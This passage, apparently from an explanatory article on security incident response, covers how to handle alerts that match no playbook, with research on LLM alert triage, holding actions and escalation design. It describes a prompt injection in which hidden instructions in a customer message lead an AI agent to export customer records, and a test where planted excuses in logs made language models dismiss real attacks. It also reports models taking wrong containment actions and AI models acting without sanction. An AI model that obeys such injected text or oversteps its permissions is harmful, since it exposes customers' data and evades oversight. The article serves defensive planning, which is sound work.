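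Canale also built a simulated company with 26 types of attack, ten of which Canale wrote after the detection rules were tuned. A complete system, with a language model reviewing some of its alerts, found 113 of 128 attacks of the earlier types (88%) but only 14 of 81 of the later types (17%), with about six false alarms a day. The system would probably do worse at a real company, because the simulation gave it unusually complete logs. In real login records from the LANL dataset, with a limit of ten false alarms a day, Canale's systems only once found activity by the testers who played the intruders.

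### Whether language models know when to abstain

Unlike a three-category classifier, a language model can answer "I don't know", but it may not do so when it should. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on questions from 20 datasets, and many of the questions were impossible to answer. Training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse at abstaining on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models have some internal ability to detect that a problem can't be solved, but their answers often don't indicate this.

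A model that uses its own confidence to decide whether to answer may still answer when that confidence is too low. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B became more likely to abstain than to answer only when its confidence fell below about 39%. Under Chow's rule, that threshold makes sense if abstaining costs 61% as much as a mistake. For the order server, where a wrong isolation costs £100,000, calling an analyst would have to cost £61,000 to justify the same threshold.

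Newer models may be better at telling when a threat fits no category. *Kierston & KierstonBench* (2026) tested models on simulated crime investigations and found that OpenAI's GPT-6 models abstained on shooting cases in which every model that answered lost points. However, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol also abstained on a task that most models solved, so a general tendency to refuse may explain part of the difference. Each model attempted each type of task only once.

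Those were not security tasks. Barnes (2026), in *OpenSec*, comes closer to incident response. Each model could read the logs, alerts and emails of a simulated break-in while it was still going on, and could isolate machines, block web domains and reset accounts. Four models handled 40 incidents each:

| Model | Incidents in which it took containment action | Incidents with at least one wrong containment |
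|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% |

When the models acted, they correctly identified the real threat, but they often took containment action against harmless targets too. The model that checked most often looked up trusted evidence about the target before 54% of its containment actions. All the attacks followed a familiar path from phishing to data theft, so the models' errors came from acting too readily rather than from facing a new kind of threat. Barnes's scoring may have encouraged haste, since it deducted points for every extra step and capped the penalties for wrong containment, though it didn't penalise a model for failing to contain the attack.

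A model that reviews alerts can wrongly dismiss a real attack. In one of Canale's tests, Gemini 4 removed about 90% of false alarms, but it also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that earlier stages had found. Canale's usual safeguard let a model close an alert only if it output a confidence of at least 0.9. This was useless for the small models that Canale had trained for the job, because they output 0.9 every time.

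The rewards used in training may also discourage abstention. Canale trained a small model with 1 point for closing a false alarm and −1 for closing a real attack. Sending an alert to an analyst scored 0.5 if it was an attack and nothing otherwise. If p is the probability of an attack, closing the alert scores an average of 1 − 2p, and sending it on scores 0.5p. Closing therefore scores higher whenever p is below 0.4, but few companies would want to dismiss an alert with a 39% chance of being real. Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about attack types it hadn't seen. Afterwards it closed between 43% and 86%, depending on the run. Canale suspects that the reward scheme caused the increase but could not confirm it.

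Results are somewhat better for familiar attacks. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that GPT-5 recognised nearly all the false alarms among 135 alerts from two public datasets, while identifying most real attacks. One of the datasets, CIC-IDS2017, was years old by then, so the result is only weak evidence of how the model would handle new threats.

Better instructions might also help. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), a second model reviews the first one's conclusion. Before an alert is dismissed, the reviewer must check whether the evidence supports a harmless explanation or merely fails to show an attack. An approved migration would explain the copied customer records, but the absence of malware would not.

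### Attackers who imitate something familiar

The left-out attacks in these tests were not designed to look familiar, but a real intruder can study what the company considers normal and stay close to it. If clerks export 500 records in an afternoon, he can do the same. He is then in the overlap where Fang and colleagues showed that software has no reliable way to learn the difference. Imitation slows him down, though, because copying 100,000 records at 500 a day would take 200 days.

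Attackers can also choose among methods, so a detector's average success rate may be misleading. Zaro's random forest found 76% of left-out attacks on average but only 48% of port scans. An intruder who knew this would prefer port scans if they served his purpose.

An open-set check doesn't help if an intruder makes the order server look infected so that the system will isolate it. The activity closely matches ransomware, so the check won't make the system abstain.

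Some evidence is harder for an attacker to fake. Zaro let a simulated attacker make large changes to the traffic it controlled and see the detector's score after each change. The convolutional network then detected only 19% of known attacks, but both tree-based detectors still detected more than 99%. Zaro suggests, but did not check, that the trees relied more on things the attacker couldn't change, such as the victim's replies.

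Canale also tested how easily false explanations in the logs mislead a language model. A program wrote the explanations in fields that an attacker would control, such as the stated reason for an action, and tried again whenever one failed. Within eight attempts, it got a small Gemini model to dismiss 56% of the attacks that the model had previously kept open. Gemini 4 dismissed 17% within four attempts. The explanations that worked were plausible excuses, such as an authorised repair, rather than instructions to the model.

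### Signs of an attack that need no category

Supporters of automatic escalation can reply that software can escalate an unfamiliar attack without recognising it as unfamiliar, as long as it detects something that should never happen. A company can make this possible by planting decoys, which are fake files, accounts or records that nobody has a legitimate reason to use.

The invented company could add fake customers to its database and raise an alert if anyone exports one. If an intruder copies a random share f of the records and there are k decoys, the chance that he takes at least one is

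1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

With 20 decoys, an intruder who copies 5% of the records has a 64% chance of copying at least one decoy. With 100 decoys, the chance is over 99%. This works equally well whether a thief, a disgruntled employee or a confused AI agent does the copying. It doesn't work if the intruder can recognise the decoys, or if he picks out particular customers instead of copying at random. The nightly backup also copies the decoys, so the company would have to exempt it, and an intruder who took over the backup account would go undetected.

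Rules that forbid particular effects work similarly. The company might forbid its customer-service agent from exporting more than ten records an hour, whatever the reason. Bulk copying would then raise an alert within the first hour.

Canale's experiments give some support to rules of this kind. In the simulated company, large thefts of data that showed up in only one log escaped every system that kept false alarms within the daily limit. Canale then added a check that compared each account's reads from each table with the normal amount for that hour, and a similar check on copying between sites. Together they caught 29 of the 39 thefts without adding false alarms. Checks that ignored the hour flagged nightly backups and missed most of the unusual copying between sites. Canale designed the checks after seeing which attacks had escaped, so they might do less well against others.

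Canale's complete system also sent some alerts straight to analysts, so the language model could not dismiss them. It did this when there was a rare and severe warning sign or when the combined evidence put the risk at 0.9 or more. Of the 127 attacks the system found, 102 reached analysts this way.

Rules about forbidden effects, like the triggers OpenAI plans for its agents, cover only what somebody has thought of in advance. A limit on exports would not catch the extortionist who alters a few delivery addresses at a time, since staff change addresses every day. When a decoy or a rule raises an alert, the analyst learns that something is wrong but not what kind of attack it is, so the software can't choose a playbook from the alert.

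## What to do when no category fits and no one has decided

If an alert matches no playbook and the platform leaves it in a queue until morning, any attack behind it also continues until morning. The company has then chosen to wait, even if nobody meant to. It would do better to choose in advance what the system does by default with such alerts until a person decides.

In August 2026, after AI models took unsanctioned actions on the internet during testing, NCSC chief technology officer Ollie Whitehouse called for "clear plans for responding when the unexpected happens". Nelson and colleagues accept that nobody can write detailed procedures for every situation. They suggest covering the most common types of incident, plus a few processes that a company may need in any emergency, such as redeploying its main login system. A default response for cases these don't cover would fit well alongside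 them.

### Four defaults

The system can wait, gather evidence, take a holding action or shut things down.

Waiting does no harm if the activity is innocent, and it is the right response to most oddities on a network, but it is a bad one when the damage can't be undone. The security firm Cyber Insight points out, in ITWeb's *Cyber Insight urges businesses to test what happens when AI-enabled security gets*, that restoring access after an unnecessary restriction is a different problem from recovering information that has left the organisation. The invented company can restore a wrongly suspended account in minutes, but it can't get copied customer records back.

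The software can copy logs, save the contents of a machine's memory and list its open connections without disrupting anyone's work, and this evidence can change the response. In Help Net Security's *A CISO walks through executive incident response hour by hour* (2026), Mario DiNatale, security chief at Odyssey Group, describes a simulated attack in which a trusted vendor's update brings in what looks like ransomware but is actually a wiper, malware that permanently destroys data. A company that negotiated immediately might pay for a key that doesn't exist, so DiNatale wants proof that decryption is possible before any talk of a ransom.

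Gathering evidence doesn't slow the attack, though. Some organisations divert an intruder into a sandbox, a closed-off environment where they can watch him. Nelson and colleagues warn that this delays containment and that he may gain more access in the meantime, and they want the legal department to discuss it first. Diverting an intruder is therefore a poor choice for software to make alone.

Shutting systems down stops most attacks, but it also stops most of the business. It makes sense when malware is destroying machines by the minute and the company can start everything up again. In July 2026 the NCSC published guidance on recovering from highly disruptive attacks and, in an accompanying blog post, recommended rehearsing shutdown and restart, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance to Aid Incident Response and Recovery*. A company that has never restarted its order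 system from cold doesn't know whether restarting it would take an hour or a week.

A holding action is a limited, reversible step that slows possible harm until a person decides what to do. The software can gather evidence at the same time.

### What a holding action leaves running

Dan Brostron of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks argues that quarantining computers and disabling accounts is very disruptive when the detection is wrong. According to SC Media, he prefers playbooks that reduce a user's privileges, require extra proof of identity, or put a computer into a restricted "risk state" while analysts investigate. His employer sells software that does this, and he offers no figures on how often these measures stop an attack.

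The table gives five holding actions that the invented company could use.

| Holding action | What it hinders | What keeps running | How an intruder could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove administrator rights | Installing programs, switching off security tools | Ordinary work | Steal data that the account can still read |
| Require fresh authentication | Use of a stolen password | Everything, once the user has proved who she is | Trick her into approving the login |
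| Limit exports to ten records an hour | Bulk theft of data | Small exports and all other work | Use a second account |
| Freeze new accounts and permissions | Gaining a wider or more lasting hold | Existing accounts | Use the access he already has |
| End the current session | Whatever he is doing now | The account itself | Log in again |

Some of these measures do nothing in the wrong setting. Requiring a fresh login can help verify a person's identity, but the company's AI agent works through a service account and can't confirm a login by phone. The company can choose a measure by asking which function is in danger, as nuclear operators do. If customer records are leaving, it should slow exports, whoever is behind them.

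Work that continues under a hold isn't necessarily safe. The Local Government Association advises English councils that cloud services such as email may appear unaffected by an attack, but that staff may still need to check whether somebody has taken over the accounts.

Engineers who keep large online services running use a similar idea. In *Generic mitigations*, Mace (2020) argues that every service should have at least one or two generic mitigations ready, which are standard actions that reduce the impact of a breakage. She adds that these will stop working unless teams maintain and use them. A limit on exports could easily stop working if the company replaced its export tool and nobody moved the limit to the new one. A holding action can also warn an intruder that someone has noticed him, just as isolating his laptop can.

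### Choosing without a probability of attack

The earlier rule for acting or waiting depends on p, the probability of a real attack, which nobody can estimate for an unfamiliar event. The company can choose without p by using minimax regret. An option's regret is how much more it loses than the best option would have lost in the same circumstances. The company finds the greatest regret each option could have and picks the option whose greatest regret is smallest.

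Suppose the AI agent is copying customer records. The company could wait, restrict the agent to ten exports an hour, or isolate the server that runs the export tool, which also sends delivery addresses to couriers. The losses below are in thousands of pounds.

| | Loss if it is an attack | Loss if it is innocent | Regret if it is an attack | Regret if it is innocent | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
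| Wait | 100 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Restrict | 30 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Isolate | 10 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

If the activity is an attack, isolating is best and loses 10, so waiting has a regret of 100 − 10, or 90. If the activity is innocent, waiting is best and loses nothing, so isolating has a regret of 40. Restricting never has a regret above 20, so the company should restrict.

Different figures can lead to a different choice:

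- If the intruder has a second account, so that restricting the agent still loses 60 in an attack, its greatest regret rises to 50 and the company should isolate.
- If the couriers have their own copy of the addresses and isolating costs only 15 when the activity is innocent, its greatest regret is 15. The company should again isolate.
- If the records are nearly worthless and an attack costs 14, 12 or 10 under the three options, the greatest regrets are 4, 5 and 40. The company should wait.
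- If the threat is a wiper, the losses in an attack might be 2,000 for waiting, 1,500 for restricting, 900 for isolating and 150 for shutting everything down. Even if a needless shutdown costs 300, it has the smallest greatest regret, at 300, and the company should shut down.

The method doesn't use p, but the company can still check which values of p would make its answer wrong. In the original table, restricting has the lowest average loss whenever p is between about 7% and 64%. An analyst who can't give a number for p may still be confident that it lies within this wide range. Outside the range, the method does badly. If only one such alert in 100 is an attack, waiting loses £1,000 on average and restricting loses £5,250. A company that restricted something after every odd event would pay that difference many times a day, so the method suits only alerts that already give good reason for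 concern.

An option that nobody would choose can also change the answer, which is a stranger fault. Suppose restricting loses 45 in an attack. Restricting then has a greatest regret of 35, against 40 for isolating, so the company should restrict. Now add a total shutdown that nobody would pick, which loses nothing in an attack and 300 otherwise. It lowers the best possible loss in an attack from 10 to 0. The greatest regret rises to 45 for restricting and stays at 40 for isolating, so the company should now isolate. The people who draw up the table should therefore list only options they would seriously consider.

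### Acting as the evidence accumulates

In the table, the company decides only once, but new evidence arrives every minute. Optimal stopping is the branch of mathematics about when to stop watching and act.

Hammar and Stadler (2021), in *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping*, applied it to a defender who sees security alerts and login attempts at regular intervals. After each observation the defender updates b, the probability that an intrusion has started, and then either acts or continues to watch. Acting is best when

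value of acting now ≥ value of continuing for one more step + average value of the best choices after that

The last term averages over everything the defender might see next. Hammar and Stadler prove that one optimal policy is to act as soon as b rises above a fixed threshold.

Suppose an intrusion has a 1% chance of starting in any minute. A burst of failed logins occurs in 40% of minutes during an intrusion and in 5% of other minutes. If b, the estimated probability that an intrusion is under way, starts at zero, one burst raises it to 7%, a second in the next minute to 42%, and a third to 86%. With a threshold of 80%, the software acts after the third burst. If the second minute had been quiet, b would have fallen to about 5%.

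In *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (2021), Hammar and Stadler let the defender act several times, again using thresholds to choose when. The search is much easier because the software only has to learn a few thresholds, not a separate answer for every possible history. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, describes a test on a virtual copy of a network with 31 servers, where the method did better than leading reinforcement learning and change detection methods.

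The defender has to know three things: how often intrusions start, how likely each observation is with and without an intrusion, and how bad each outcome would be. Researchers can get these from a test network for attacks they run on it. With a new kind of attack, the defender again doesn't know what the attack looks like. If an intruder's activity causes no extra failed logins, b stays near 2% through the quiet minutes and the software will probably never act, however long the intruder stays.

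The structure is still useful without exact numbers. The losses in the regret table imply a threshold of about 7% for restricting and about 64% for isolating, so the company can restrict early and isolate only after more evidence. Restricting also reduces the harm an attack does per minute while the company waits for that evidence.

### How long people take to decide

A hold has to last until somebody decides, and there is little measured evidence of how long that takes. Florian Roth, an experienced practitioner, has said that a decision to take a production system offline can take an hour, though this is an observation rather than a measurement. Mondaq's *Frontier AI Models And Cybersecurity Readiness* reports that Unit 42, a threat research team, reviewed more than 750 major incidents and found that in the fastest cases attackers went from first access to stealing data in 72 minutes. In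 those cases, an hour's deliberation would have left 12 minutes to act, even if an alert had fired at the moment of entry.

Surveys suggest that the delay has more to do with authority than technology. TechTarget's *The incident response mistake 73% of leaders make* describes a 2026 survey of 600 senior security decision-makers by Sygnia, an incident response firm. Although 99% of organisations had a formal response plan, 73% of respondents said they would not be fully ready to carry it out if a major attack came the next day, and 90% expected to struggle to coordinate the people involved. Matthew Mosley of Sygnia says respondents felt that executives, lawyers and communications staff slowed escalation. Sygnia sells help with such problems, and its survey asked for opinions but did not measure how long decisions took.

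The TechRadar opinion article *The new cyber gap is response latency* describes a delay in which the alert has fired and people have joined the call, but they are still working out what sort of problem they have, which systems to isolate first and which service must stay up. A company can settle some of this beforehand, such as which services are critical and who may disconnect them, but it can't know in advance what an unfamiliar event is, and the hold should give people time to work that out.

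### Designing the escalation

An escalation path for cases no playbook covers must specify who gets the call, what evidence they receive, how long they have, what happens if they don't answer, and when the hold ends.

One named person should decide. DiNatale's walkthrough includes appointing a crisis manager and defining who can approve what, and Nelson and colleagues suggest assigning a lead to each incident. For incidents involving AI, Gartner's Craig Porter also wants legal staff, the model's owner, compliance, human resources and business owners to take part in triage, according to TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*. All five may help over the following days, but waiting for them before making the first decision would cause the same delay that Sygnia's respondents complained about. In the first half-hour, the analyst probably needs only the agent's owner,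 who can explain what the agent was supposed to do.

The company also needs a way to reach people that doesn't depend on the systems under attack, since an intruder may be reading its email. The analyst needs to verify callers too, because an intruder could phone her, pose as the agent's owner and ask her to lift the restriction. SC Media's *Preparing for AI-enabled incidents* warns that a voice that sounds like the finance chief's no longer proves who is calling, and that a callback works only if the employee gets the number from somewhere other than the suspicious request.

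The message to the analyst should include what the software observed, what it has already done, what is still running and what nobody knows yet. Nelson and colleagues list factors for judging an incident's priority that would also be useful here, including how critical the system is, what data is involved, how far the activity has progressed and how recoverable the damage is. The message should state plainly that no category matched, because an opening such as "possible stolen account, 41%" might lead the analyst to spend her first ten minutes investigating that possibility.

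The deadline for a human decision should depend on how much harm the hold still lets through. Suppose a real attack would still cause £100 of harm a minute, and the next, stronger step costs £3,000. After 30 minutes the harm will have reached £3,000, so the system should take the stronger step then if nobody has decided. In a real attack, this rule ensures that the company never loses more than twice what it would have lost if it had known from the start how long the attack would last. Computer scientists call this the ski-rental problem, after a skier who must decide when to stop renting skis and buy them without knowing how many more times she will go. The guarantee doesn't cover innocent activity, where the company would lose £3,000 because nobody decided in time.

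Calling several people in turn makes it less likely that no one answers. If each has a 70% chance of answering within ten minutes, the chance that at least one of three answers within half an hour is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. This assumes that their reasons for not answering are unrelated, which is false if they are all at an office party or busy with other attacks. Help Net Security reports that the Cloud Security Alliance's draft briefing mentions attacks on several sites at once, faced by response teams built for one incident.

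If nobody answers, the system can keep the hold, tighten it or release it. Somebody has to approve that choice in advance, under the same limits on damage as any other automatic action. For the AI agent, the company might let the system suspend the account. For the order server, where every stronger step stops sales, the company might have the system keep the hold and continue calling.

The company also has to choose whether holds expire automatically. If a hold lapses after four hours, an intruder who knows this can wait. If it never lapses, forgotten restrictions build up until people can't do their jobs and start to work around them. The system could ask for a decision before the hold expires, renew a mild hold once if nobody replies, and then call a manager. A hold that seriously disrupts work should have a shorter limit.

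People also need to feel able to decide. In its recovery guidance, the NCSC acknowledges the guilt and blame that follow an attack and tells leaders "to avoid rushing to judgement", according to Professional Security's *NCSC guidance on recovery*. An analyst who expects a reprimand for stopping sales will be tempted to leave the decision to someone else.

### Event C from alert to decision

Suppose the invented company now has such a process and the alarm for exports of more than ten records an hour. The agent starts copying records on Thursday evening, after most staff have gone home.

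| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 18:00 | The agent begins to copy 200 customer records a minute |
| 18:01 | The alarm fires and no playbook matches. The platform limits the agent to ten exports an hour, saves its instructions, messages and logs, and pages the on-call analyst |
| 18:11 | The analyst hasn't answered, so the platform pages a colleague |
| 18:14 | The colleague answers and phones the agent's owner, using a number from a printed list |
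| 18:25 | The owner confirms that nobody asked for an export |
| 18:30 | The colleague suspends the agent's account |
| 19:10 | She finds a customer's message with hidden instructions to send the records to an outside address, described as a "migration" |

By 18:30 the agent has copied about 210 records. If the default had been to wait, it would have copied 6,000 by then, and 12,000 if the decision had taken an hour. If the export had been a genuine migration that somebody forgot to announce, the hold would have delayed it by about half an hour.

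Even so, the process did not protect the first 200 records, and the company has to find out whether it must notify those customers. The colleague also has to check whether other accounts have been sending records out. Nelson and colleagues warn that responders who look only at the obvious target may underestimate an incident and let it continue elsewhere.

### Turning the case into a new category

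The NCSC's guidance divides recovery into three stages. Security.NL's *Britse overheid komt met advies voor herstel van ontwrichtende cyberaanval* reports that in the first hours the organisation sets up a command structure, decides whether to switch off or disconnect systems, checks its backups and identifies its vital functions. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it then restores minimum viable operations, with temporary workarounds if necessary. It fixes the causes and rebuilds only in the final stage, using what it has learned.

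Nelson and colleagues want organisations to share lessons as soon as they find them, since recovery may take weeks or months. The company can do this and still take time to review the incident if it writes a temporary rule straight away and a proper category later. On Friday it could stop all its AI agents from using the export tool for two weeks. That would give it time for the review Nelson and colleagues describe, in which everyone involved goes over what happened, what people did and how well it worked.

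The company should first decide whether it needs a new category. If a playbook costs £6,000 a year to write, test and maintain, and saves £2,000 per incident compared with the default of a hold and a phone call, it pays for itself only if that kind of incident happens at least three times a year. For rarer incidents, the default is good enough unless the harm is much greater.

If the company goes ahead, the main danger is a rule that fits the last incident too closely. An engineer might write a rule that triggers when a customer's message contains the word "migration" and the customer-service agent then opens the export tool. The rule would have caught Event C, but that isn't evidence that it works, because the engineer designed it around that event. The next attacker could avoid it by using another word. A rule against any account that exports more than ten records an hour would be too broad,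 because it would stop clerks who export 500 in an afternoon.

A better rule might cover any software account that uses any tool to export more customer records than its job requires. To compare the rules, the team can change one detail of Event C at a time: the wording of the message, the software account, the tool, the hour and the destination. The engineer's rule misses the first three variants, while the broader rule catches all five. This is a modest test because the team came up with the variants itself.

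The team should then run the rule on old logs to count false alarms. If it raises none in 90 days of records, the true rate could still be as high as about one a month, at 95% confidence. The company will have to exempt the nightly backup, as it would for decoys, or give it its own limit. After that, the rule can run in audit mode for a few weeks, as Microsoft's new detectors do.

The name of the category matters too. Porter predicts that at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions will come from breaches of internal policy, such as oversharing or misguided AI behaviour, rather than malicious attacks. TechTarget gives no basis for the figure, but if it is roughly right, a category called "hijacked AI agent" would send analysts looking for an intruder who usually isn't there. "Unauthorised export by a software account" describes what happened without assuming a cause.

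Managers then approve the new playbook in the usual form. It might permit the platform to suspend any software account that breaks the rule, apart from the backup account, for 90 days. Managers should be able to approve it quickly. According to Help Net Security, the Cloud Security Alliance counts buying processes that can't adopt a new defence within two to four weeks among the hardest gaps in defence. An approval committee that meets once a quarter would be even slower.

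Before renewing the approval, the company should test the playbook in realistic simulations. An NCSC technology chief, whom the agency names only as Ralph B, argues that these prepare people better than discussions around a table, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Some simulations should match no playbook, as Event C did, so that staff also practise using the default. If nobody can say at the end of the 90 days what the new playbook has caught or whom it has wrongly locked out, the company should let it lapse and go back to the hold and the phone call.
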